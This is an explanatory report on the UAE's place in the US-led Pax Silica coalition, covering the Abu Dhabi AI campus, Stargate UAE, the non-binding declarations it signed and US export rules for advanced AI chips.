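# The UAE in Pax Silica: its position between American and Chinese AI technology

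## The UAE's AI plans and the suppliers they depend on

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates on the Persian Gulf, with about eleven million inhabitants and some of the world's largest oil reserves. Abu Dhabi, its capital and richest member, wants AI to become one of the industries that replace oil income. The United States is the UAE's main military partner and the source of its advanced AI chips. China is its largest trading partner, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. On 14 January 2026 the UAE joined Pax Silica, a coalition that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, by signing the non-binding Pax Silica Declaration. How far the UAE can lean towards either country depends on which parts of AI it has to buy rather than provide for itself.

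### The layers of an AI ecosystem

An AI ecosystem is the set of layers that AI runs on, together with the firms that supply them. Someone in Dubai who types a question into a chatbot is using an application. The application passes the question to a model, the trained program that composes the answer. The model runs on computers that the chatbot's owner typically rents from a cloud company. Specialised chips do the calculations, in a data centre that holds thousands of them. Networks connect the chips to one another and to the user's phone, and every layer of equipment needs electricity.

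| Layer | Main American suppliers | Main Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | GE Vernova (gas turbines), Tesla (batteries) | JinkoSolar (solar panels), CATL and BYD (batteries) |
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Cerebras | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Data centres (servers) | Dell, Supermicro | Inspur, Huawei |
| Networks | Cisco, Arista | Huawei, ZTE |
| Cloud | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent |
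| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI |
| Applications | ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot | Doubao, DeepSeek's chatbot |

A buyer can change supplier far more easily at some layers than at others. Several Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, so a company in Abu Dhabi can run a Chinese model on American chips in an Emirati building. Changing chip supplier is much harder, because engineers have written most AI software for Nvidia's processors and moving it to Huawei's takes work. Whether the UAE uses American or Chinese AI therefore depends on the layer.

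The UAE has its own firms in most layers of the AI industry, but none that makes advanced AI chips. Khazna builds data centers, the telecoms groups e& and du run the networks, Core42 sells cloud services, and a state research institute in Abu Dhabi trains the Falcon models.

### G42, Core42, MGX and Sheikh Tahnoon

G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company, a holding group with businesses ranging from data centres to health care and satellites. It was founded in 2018 and had 25,000 staff by May 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. Core42 is its cloud and data-centre unit. G42 also owns most of Khazna, which is building the Abu Dhabi campus, while MGX and the American private-equity firm Silver Lake hold minority stakes, according to MEED's *Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*.

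G42's shareholders are a mix of Emirati and American investors. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, acquired its stake by transferring two of its companies, Khazna and the IT firm Injazat, to G42, according to OER Live's *Mubadala takes stake in G42*. Silver Lake has a minority stake, as does Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on G42's board alongside senior Abu Dhabi officials, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*.

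MGX is a state-backed investment firm that buys stakes in AI companies, most of them American, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Mubadala and G42 founded it in March 2024, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*. In the spring of 2026 it co-led a $122 billion funding round for OpenAI, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026).

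Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs both G42 and MGX. He is a brother of the UAE's president, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the country's national security adviser. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, the government body that announced MGX's creation, and oversees much of Abu Dhabi's other investment wealth, including the sovereign fund ADIA, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi assesses plans for sovereign funds in turbulent year*. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs Mubadala, also sits on G42's board and is the council's secretary general.

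American officials who set conditions for G42 are therefore, in effect, bargaining with the UAE's national security adviser. That probably makes G42's promises more credible, because he can commit the state. It also makes them harder to verify from inside the country, because it is not obvious which Emirati body could check on him.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and Stargate UAE

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus, which the two governments unveiled on 15 May 2025 during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi. *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) describes a plan for ten square miles of data centres with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, more than any other AI site outside the United States. The industry measures sites in watts because electricity limits how many chips can run, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.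 G42 builds the campus, and American companies help operate it.

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster inside the campus. Its participants announced it a week later, on 22 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025). Stargate is OpenAI's programme of very large data centres. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presents the Abu Dhabi cluster as the first one abroad. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to EnterpriseAM. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, Cisco the networking equipment and SoftBank some of the investment, according to Fast Company Middle East. SoftBank is Japanese, and all the other foreign partners are American.

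Most of the planned customers are also American. The Commerce Department described the campus's computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon, that run cloud services on a huge scale. *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centres, lists G42 as the "likely" owner of Stargate UAE's chips and OpenAI as their user. A G42 executive said in 2025 that the company was in talks with more American hyperscalers about the other 4 gigawatts. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could also connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. But the UAE is largely a landlord, and counting the campus's gigawatts as Emirati computing power would overstate what the country controls.

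As of early December 2026, none of this capacity was confirmed to be running. Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November, listed current power as zero, though its latest satellite picture was a year old. On 8 December, Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings meant to hold the first 200 megawatts (also reported in Nagraj 2026, *UAE–US AI Campus*). According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test power, cooling and equipment before operations begin. A year earlier, the target for completing this phase had been the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*).

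In The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), G42 said the full gigawatt would take about three years from October 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate is January 2028, when it thinks the cluster could hold the equivalent of about two million H100s, an older Nvidia chip used as a yardstick. That estimate now looks optimistic, and late 2028 seems a safer guess. Epoch assumed that work on eight more buildings began around the end of 2025 or in the following months, and that each takes a year and a half, but Khazna was only mobilising for its next phase in December 2026.

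The Commerce Department named nuclear, solar and gas as power sources for the campus. The UAE has four reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi city. It is also pairing solar farms with batteries to deliver electricity round the clock, with Chinese firms supplying much of the equipment, and the state power buyer may be planning more gas turbines, according to Hundt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026*. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reported that at full capacity the campus could use as much power as a quarter of current national demand. That is consistent with the country's 2025 consumption of 173 terawatt-hours, since 5 gigawatts running without a break comes to about 44 terawatt-hours a year.

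Independent forecasters do not seem to expect anything like that soon. Hundt and colleagues cite the consultancy Wood Mackenzie's estimate that all the UAE's data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use a little over 6 by 2030. Stargate UAE alone would need nearly 9 at full capacity. Either the estimate is too low or the cluster will still be partly empty at the end of the decade.

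### What the UAE offers, and what it cannot make

American companies could build all this at home, so the UAE has to give them a reason to build there. Energy is one attraction. The country has gas, sun and working nuclear reactors, and its government can carry out a decision to build a power station. Hundt and colleagues explain that long-term contracts with a single government-owned buyer keep electricity prices low.

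Capital is probably the bigger draw, since few other host countries could pay for data centres both at home and abroad. The UAE has committed to investing $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, with AI at the centre, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Middle East AI News reported that, under the 2025 framework, the UAE also promised to spend a dollar on AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar it spends on data centres in the region.

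The UAE's location offers a foothold in markets where American cloud companies expect to compete with Chinese ones, but the argument that it brings computing close to users is weaker than it sounds. The Commerce Department said "nearly half of the global population" lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE, close enough for quick responses. That circle takes in most of India, Pakistan, Iran, Turkey, Egypt and Ethiopia, but by a rough count it holds about 2.4 billion people, or roughly 30% of humanity. The reduction in delay is also small. A signal through optical fibre needs at least 30 milliseconds or so to travel 3,200 kilometres and back, compared with more than 100 for a round trip between the Gulf and the eastern United States. A caller talking to a voice assistant might notice the difference, but somebody waiting several seconds for a written answer would not.

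Even with its money and energy, the UAE cannot produce its own chips in time for these plans. Nvidia designs its processors in California and relies on the Taiwanese company TSMC to manufacture them. TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML knows how to build. A newcomer would need these machines, thousands of experienced engineers and years of practice at raising the share of chips that work.

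The UAE has owned a large chipmaker, GlobalFoundries, for more than fifteen years through Mubadala, the company's main shareholder. But GlobalFoundries' best-known plants are in New York and Vermont, and it stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018. In 2021, G42 bought 1% of Cerebras, a Californian designer of AI chips. The two companies then built supercomputers in California, Texas and Minnesota, which G42 used remotely. Owning shares in chip companies gave the Emiratis profits and some influence, but not the right to import the chips.

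### What an export licence is

The US government grants that right through an export licence, which is permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, keeps the list of controlled items. To sell one to a country where the rules require a licence, a company applies to BIS and states the item, the quantity, the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, including State and Defense, then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions.

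The American rules still apply to a controlled chip after it is sold, so an Emirati buyer may also need American permission to resell it in a third country. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States, including in Taiwan, that depend on American designs, software or machinery.

The United States restricts exports of AI chips because the same processor can train a chatbot, help design a weapon or sift intercepted messages. Since October 2022 it has tried to keep the most advanced chips from China. A year later it extended the licence requirement to the UAE and many other countries, largely because it feared diversion, in which a controlled item, or the use of it, passes to someone the rules exclude. The obvious form is smuggling, but a Chinese company can also rent computing time on chips that stay in Abu Dhabi.

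The United States can also use licences to bargain. In return for chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story. Licensing can delay even the shipments that are approved. Core42 received one Nvidia supercomputer only in the second half of 2024, after what Middle East AI News called a lengthy approvals process. The United States has since authorised larger shipments and, in July 2026, dropped the case-by-case licence for approved buyers.

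### The Iran war in the UAE

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began large-scale air strikes on Iran, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. The strikes hit nuclear-related sites, missile bases and command centres and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Background on Iran and Operation Epic Fury*. Iran responded with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. It fired more at the UAE than at any other country, with around 550 missiles and over 2,200 drones by the Emirati defence ministry's count, as Axios' *Israel sent "Iron Dome" system and troops to UAE during Iran war* (2026) reported. Air defences stopped most of them, with help from an Israeli Iron Dome battery and its crew. The UAE also carried out dozens of air strikes on Iran, including its energy sites, using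 American and Israeli intelligence, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Jerusalem Post summarised. It has not publicly acknowledged these strikes. A ceasefire has been in place since 8 April, with at least one reported breach in August. In March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and a third in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of the site, which is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

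Reuters reported in September, citing six people familiar with the matter, that the UAE was revising its plan for the campus because of the war. The first gigawatt will probably stay where it is, with added protection. The other four will likely go to several sites around the country, some perhaps underground or inside mountains, with interceptors and jamming equipment against drones. G42 did not explicitly deny the report, but said that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were under continuous review. Nobody has published a new plan or price.

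### Dates, May 2025 to November 2026

- 15 May 2025: The US and UAE governments unveil the 5-gigawatt campus and the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.
- 22 May 2025: G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank announce Stargate UAE.
- 19 November 2025: The US Commerce Department authorises the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to G42, a figure from Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*.
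- 14 January 2026: The UAE signs the Pax Silica Declaration.
- 28 February 2026: The United States and Israel begin their strikes on Iran, and Iran begins firing on the UAE.
- March 2026: Iranian attacks damage two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE.
- 8 April 2026: A ceasefire takes effect.
- May 2026: The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, confirms the delivery of a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips.
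- July 2026: BIS moves the UAE into Country Group A:5, its list of countries with the widest licence exemptions, with special limits.
- July 2026: The UAE and US Central Command set up a joint military task force on AI in Abu Dhabi.
- 11 September 2026: Reuters reports the plan to spread the campus over several sites.
- 2 November 2026: Abu Dhabi signs agreements with OpenAI on government services and education, as reported in The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026).
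- November 2026: The United States and nine partners, the UAE among them, sign the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

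## What signing the declaration commits the UAE to

The Pax Silica Declaration is about 500 words long and does not legally bind the UAE. Signatory governments state shared beliefs about AI and supply chains and say they intend to work together. *Japan-U.S. Joint Statement on the Eve of the Pax Silica Summit* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2025) includes the full text from the December 2025 launch. The Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*, a copy from September 2026, has the same wording, so the UAE, which signed between those dates, almost certainly signed the same text.

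### The text, clause by clause

The topics cover nearly everything that AI runs on, so the verbs are the better guide to what a signatory has taken on.

| Topic | Verb | What the signatories say |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chains and AI | "recognize" | Reliable supply chains and trustworthy systems matter to everyone's security |
| Partnership | "declare our shared vision" | They will work more closely on investment security, infrastructure and incentives |
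| Layers of technology | "encourage" | Partners should cooperate on software, models, networks, chips, manufacturing, logistics, minerals and energy |
| Companies | "believe", "seek" | Private money and firms with complementary strengths can make supply chains safer |
| AI vendors | "support" | Members should promote a shared and trusted group of developers and vendors |
| Dependence | "believe" | Economic security requires fewer "excessive dependencies" and more reliable suppliers |
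| Access | "will endeavor" | Trusted partners should get access to the full range of AI technology |
| Unfair trade | "understand", "intend" | Members should coordinate against dumping and overcapacity, with joint steps "as appropriate" |
| Sensitive technology | "understand the importance of" | Members should cooperate in enforcing their own protective policies |
| Networks | "seek" | Members should build trusted communications systems, cables and data centres |

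The clause on access matters most to Abu Dhabi. It is the only place where the signatories write "we will", and they promise only to try. On a generous reading, it is an American offer to sell the UAE chips, since the United States has most of the technology that the other members want. But the text has no definition of a trusted partner and no statement that signing makes a country one. If BIS rejected every Emirati application for a year, the UAE could complain about a lack of American effort but could not claim that the United States had broken an agreement.

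The clause on dependence is equally vague. It sets no threshold for excessive dependence, so an Emirati official could argue in good faith that a country with Chinese batteries, American chips and Korean-built reactors does not depend too much on any one country.

On security, the signatories come closest to accepting a duty when they mention cooperation in enforcing "our respective policies" against "undue access, influence, or control". "Respective" means that each government keeps its own rules, and the others only acknowledge the importance of helping to enforce them. For the UAE, this applies to American laws that forbid passing a chip to a Chinese buyer, but it doesn't restrict the UAE's use of a Chinese supplier that Emirati law allows, since there is no Emirati policy to enforce.

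The declaration sets no penalties for members that ignore it, lists no suppliers to avoid and gives members no right to buy chips. It has no budget, secretariat, deadlines or procedure for settling disputes. It also has no procedure for leaving, and members do not need one because the declaration does not bind them.

The declaration does not name China, though the drafters clearly had it in mind, since "overcapacity", "dumping" and "non-market practices" are words that American and European officials have used about Chinese industry for years. The State Department's Clean Network campaign of 2020, by contrast, named Huawei and ZTE as suppliers to keep out. A government that signs Pax Silica takes no public position on any Chinese company, which probably made signing easier for the UAE, whose largest trading partner is China.

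### Declaration, treaty, export rule and contract

A treaty is a written agreement that governments intend to be binding under international law. If one side breaks it, the other can demand a remedy or suspend its own obligations. The UAE has a binding agreement with the United States on civilian nuclear energy, made in 2009, in which it agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel domestically. American negotiators have thus obtained a binding commitment from the UAE before, but they accepted a much looser arrangement for Pax Silica.

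The governments settled for a political declaration, in which they state publicly what they intend to do. The main penalty for not doing it is a loss of trust. *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain* (Ng, 2025) described the text as non-binding when the first countries signed, and Reuters used the same word eight months later. The Declaration also avoids "shall", "agree" and "undertake", which the State Department's guidance advises officials not to use in non-binding documents.

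A non-binding declaration can still matter. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was also non-binding, yet Western governments and Soviet dissidents cited its human-rights passages for years to press Moscow. American officials can cite Pax Silica to press the UAE in the same way, and the Emiratis can cite the access clause in response.

Export rules are American law. BIS can write and change them without Abu Dhabi's signature, and companies that break them, including Emirati ones, risk fines or a ban on buying American technology. A commercial contract binds only its parties. If Nvidia sells servers to G42, each can hold the other to price and delivery, but the contract does not replace a required export licence. The UAE's chips arrive under export rules and contracts, and the Declaration is at most a reason for American officials to write more generous rules.

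### The signing in Abu Dhabi

Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, and Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, signed the Declaration at the Zayed National Museum in Abu Dhabi. The foreign trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, also attended, according to Virgin Radio Dubai. Helberg was on a tour of the region and had signed with Qatar two days before.

Both men described the signing as more significant than the declaration's wording suggests. Helberg said the two countries were moving beyond "the traditional dynamics of buyer and seller", according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals*. Al Hajeri said the UAE, as a trusted partner, would be able to fast-track its investments through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. He also spoke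 of access to technology that many countries do not have, "but in a very structured way".

The Declaration's only language relevant to that committee is a general phrase about investment security. President Trump ordered a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries in February 2025, ten months before Pax Silica existed. Signing may help an Emirati fund qualify, but the fast track itself comes from that order. Al Hajeri's remark about structured access is more accurate, because the American licensing system provides the structure.

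Press reports disagree about some basic facts of the UAE's accession, of which the date is the easiest to settle. *UAE formally joins Pax Silica tech alliance in boost to AI sector* (Ghaith, 2026) places the ceremony on Wednesday, which was 14 January, and the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.A.E. Signs Pax Silica Declaration* gives the same date. Several articles carry the date 15 January, including Ghaith's, which Aletihad published at one minute past midnight.

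Counting the United States, Qatar was the eighth country to sign the declaration and the UAE was the ninth. According to ITIF, an American think tank, the first seven signed in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel.

Some reports wrongly say that the UAE also signed in December. Rillera, in *U.S. Launches Pax Silica Initiative to Secure Global AI Supply Chains*, listed it among the countries that had gathered in Washington "to sign". The mistake is understandable because an Emirati delegation was there, but Al Hajeri said only that the UAE had attended the launch. ITIF's list of the first seven signatories includes neither the UAE nor the Netherlands, which Rillera also listed.

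### "Operational", and the projects so far

American officials have described Pax Silica as practical from the start. The State Department's December 2025 announcement said the Declaration "operationalizes" the insight that AI is the new backbone of economic power, according to NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*. In Abu Dhabi, Helberg called the group a "real coalition of capabilities". By June he was calling it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy", according to IANS's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026).

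"Coalition of capabilities" is a fair description. Japan makes chipmaking equipment and materials, South Korea makes memory chips, Australia mines minerals, and the UAE has money and electricity. The clause on complementary strengths expresses the same idea. "Operational" is harder to defend as a description of the text, which gives Emirati ministries no clear indication of what to do differently.

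Anything operational has to be in the projects the State Department has launched under the Pax Silica name. The largest is the Pax Silica Fund. On 26 March 2026 the department announced that it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into the fund, for minerals, factories and chip supply chains, and that it hoped private investors and sovereign wealth funds would add to this. The announcement did not provide the money, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The UAE would presumably join the fund as an investor. The planned $250 million is small compared with the UAE's $1.4 trillion investment pledge to the United States, which comes to more than $380 million a day.

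A second project, Pax Pass, is a system for checking and speeding up shipments of valuable AI equipment, starting in Panama. In August the State Department gave bidders eight days to apply for up to $50 million to run what appears to be the same scheme, under the name Silicon Highway. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not verify that anyone had won or that work had begun. The scheme could eventually affect the UAE, because the department told applicants that the money might also cover other countries, and Dubai is one of the world's main re-export hubs. A customs system that tracks servers from factory to final owner would make it harder to divert them through Dubai's ports.

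The remaining projects are further from Abu Dhabi. In April the State Department outlined a 16-square-kilometre economic zone at New Clark City in the Philippines, the coalition's first infrastructure project, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*. Another project is a training scheme with Stanford University. ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* found "few tangible outcomes to date", which seems right. The Abu Dhabi campus, the project that matters most to the UAE, predates the coalition by seven months and is based on a separate agreement between the US and UAE governments.

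### More members and a looser statement

The coalition grew quickly after January. The Philippines joined in April, and the European Commission announced its signature on behalf of the EU on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), when members held their second summit in Washington. Jewish Insider counted nine new parties at that summit (*State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026), while MLex counted ten new countries (*US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). By August, ITIF put the total at 25 signatories.

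At the same summit, the State Department offered a separate joint statement to a wider group of countries. Thirty-five countries signed it, including the UAE, Qatar and Bahrain, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*. Signing this statement does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, although some headlines confused the two. Al Hajeri led an Emirati delegation that included G42, Core42, MGX and the country's telecoms regulator.

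In the Japanese foreign ministry's copy of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, the signatories favour light regulation of AI, joint research on energy and minerals, and easier flows of venture capital. They also say they will "explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" (all the layers of their AI technology) to other countries. The wording, which includes "express our desire", "aim", "plan" and "explore", is if anything weaker than the Declaration's. Like the Declaration, the statement does not mention China by name.

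The statement adds few duties for the UAE, but it suggests a role Abu Dhabi would like, as a co-exporter of American-based AI to Africa and Asia, where G42 already does business. It also weighs slightly against tighter restrictions. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI mainly "through the lens of restriction", although the coalition also wants its members to guard technology more closely. Asked about the UAE, he pointed to the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). The detailed bargaining seems to happen through that partnership.

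By August, some American officials evidently thought the commitments were too loose. Kazakhstan had joined Pax Silica in June and then the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping launched in July. The State Department drafted a letter telling all 35 signatories of the June statement that Pax Silica was "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment" and that they could not combine it with rival initiatives, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The department had not sent it by late August, according to Al Manassa, an Egyptian news site.

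The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (2026) interpreted the letter as an attempt to close the gap left by a non-binding framework. No clause of the Declaration bars a member from joining other groups, and the United States cannot add one by letter. It can still decide whom it treats as a member, which may be the only sanction available in a group without legal obligations. The threat would not affect the UAE at present, because Reuters knew of no country except Kazakhstan that had joined both groups.

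### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the UAE signed a third text, the San Francisco Declaration, at a retreat that Helberg convened for the coalition's founders. Only ten governments signed it that day: the seven from December 2025, plus Qatar, the UAE and India, which the United States had brought in or planned to invite by February. The UAE's place in this smaller group may reflect how early it joined as much as how far Washington trusts it. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days.

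The San Francisco Declaration is narrower in subject than the first two texts. Its aim is to combat the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to Combs (2026), *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) quotes the State Department as saying that the signatories set out a "common understanding" of the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure behind AI, and of the need to protect them.

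The most detailed description of that understanding is in *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. It is an AI-generated summary, so the details call for some caution. In its description, sensitive technologies include software, materials and know-how, along with the components, raw materials and machinery needed to produce them, and critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, logistics, communications, energy systems and digital platforms.

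If that is accurate, it would be hard for the UAE to maintain after November that a port in Dubai or a mobile network in Sharjah has nothing to do with Pax Silica. In January "sensitive technologies" had no definition, so an Emirati negotiator could have said the phrase meant advanced chips and little else.

A shared definition is still not a duty. The signatories imposed no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine partners sign declaration to protect AI supply chains* (2026) noted, and again they left out China's name. They proposed five working groups:

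- policies that encourage innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The last of these is the most likely to constrain the UAE, for example through common checks on who buys or rents chips. For now the groups are a proposal, and Bureaucracy Times observed that the signatories had not specified how they would carry out any of it.

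The declaration does not name China, but China's government objected to it. On 16 November Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form closed and exclusive circles around it.

### Three test cases

None of the three signed texts forbids the telecoms group e& from ordering its next mobile network from Huawei. Such an order would be hard to reconcile with the clause on trusted information networks, and harder still with the November text if communications facilities count as critical infrastructure. An American diplomat could cite both provisions to object to it. But no signatory has agreed to a list of untrusted suppliers, and the Emirati government could reply that it trusts Huawei, or that it has avoided excessive dependence by splitting the contract between Huawei and Ericsson.

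Britain signed the same two declarations as the UAE and is removing Huawei from its 5G networks by the end of 2027. It decided to do so in 2020 and later gave operators legally binding instructions under its own telecoms law, so an operator that kept Huawei's equipment would be breaking British law. Pax Silica places no such legal obligation on an Emirati operator, though keeping the equipment would embarrass the UAE's foreign ministry.

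The second case is a government service that uses a Chinese AI model. A ministry in Abu Dhabi might run one of Alibaba's downloadable models in an Emirati data centre to answer questions about visas. The signed texts do not forbid this either, and they give the American side weaker grounds to object than in Huawei's case. The June statement favours "trusted AI models", including open ones, but sets no test for which models qualify. Alibaba would not need to receive any money or data, and could not switch the model off. If the ministry instead sent citizens' questions to a chatbot hosted in China, the American side could call that "undue access" to sensitive information. In the Declaration, however, that phrase concerns technologies and infrastructure, and even there the signatories promise only to cooperate in enforcing policies they already have.

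In the third case, a Chinese company rents computing time on Nvidia chips that stay in Abu Dhabi. The signed texts do not ban this, but they bear on it more directly than on the other two cases. Such a rental can amount to diversion, and the UAE has told nine other governments that it wants to prevent unauthorised transfers of technology. BIS issues the authorisations for these chips, so whether the rental is lawful depends on who the customer is, what the customer wants to compute and the terms on which the Emirati owner received the chips. Those terms are in American licences and, since July 2026, in the export rule for approved entities. They bind the owner regardless of what its government has signed.

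## Who in the UAE may receive advanced American chips

Since 10 July 2026, BIS has let three kinds of buyer in the UAE import advanced chips without an export licence: government agencies, eight American technology companies, and G42 with its cloud unit, Core42. The permission for G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it. Everyone else in the country still has to apply for a licence, as G42 did until July.

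### Licences before 2025

The UAE first needed licences for AI chips because BIS had placed it in Country Group D:4, which covers countries that raise missile technology concerns. In October 2023, BIS widened its chip controls and applied them to D:4, D:1 (national security concerns) and D:5 (countries under an American arms embargo, including China). Close partners in Groups A:5 and A:6 were exempt, but the UAE was not.

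ThePrint reported in 2024 that G42, which has historic ties to China, was a focus of American fears that chips would be diverted. That year the Biden administration created a scheme for data centres called Validated End User. A centre that passed American checks could receive chips under a general authorisation, so its suppliers did not need a licence for each shipment. The approved list of 2026 is based on much the same idea. In the meantime, companies applied for licences individually. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s (an older Nvidia chip) in the UAE under licences from the Biden years.

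In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officers not to enforce it, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). But the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, and BIS later used it for the UAE.

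### The framework of May 2025

Two days after that announcement, during President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the two governments agreed on the framework behind the campus, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The UAE promised to make the matching investments in American data centres and to protect American technology from diversion, and it expected chips in return. The framework did not license any chips, so each shipment still needed BIS's approval.

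The figure usually attached to the framework, 500,000 chips a year, comes from Reuters, which reported in May 2025 that the two sides had a preliminary agreement on imports at that level until at least 2027, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating in the UAE. Neither government published such a figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the July 2026 rule, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), ties the new approvals to the framework and to the UAE's matching investments but gives no number of chips. The 500,000 figure is probably a fair guide to what the negotiators had in mind that week, but it isn't a quota the UAE can draw on.

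American companies got their licences first. Microsoft said that the Commerce Department had approved the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s in September 2025, this time as much newer GB300s. On 19 November, the department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements. Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, received the same allowance that day. G42's allowance was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year that Reuters had reported as its share.

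### The rule of 10 July 2026

BIS published its new rule in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule moved the UAE from Groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the group with the widest exemptions. BIS gave mostly military and commercial reasons: the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since 2024, its help during Operation Epic Fury, its investments in the United States and its own system of export controls. BIS also cited the May 2025 framework, but not Pax Silica.

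The UAE is an unusual member of A:5. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that it belongs to none of the four international regimes through which governments coordinate export controls. BIS generally trusts an A:5 country as a whole, but in the UAE it trusts only those named on a list, which it added to the regulations as "Supplement No. 8".

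Outside AI, the upgrade helps exporters considerably because it makes more licence exceptions available. These let an exporter ship a controlled item without applying for a licence, provided that the exporter meets the conditions and keeps records. Before July, for example, an American firm could not use the exception for temporary exports to show certain drones at an Emirati trade fair. The most valuable exception, Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), covers some military goods, commercial satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and nuclear power. In most A:5 countries any eligible buyer can receive items under STA, but in the UAE only buyers that BIS has listed for it can.

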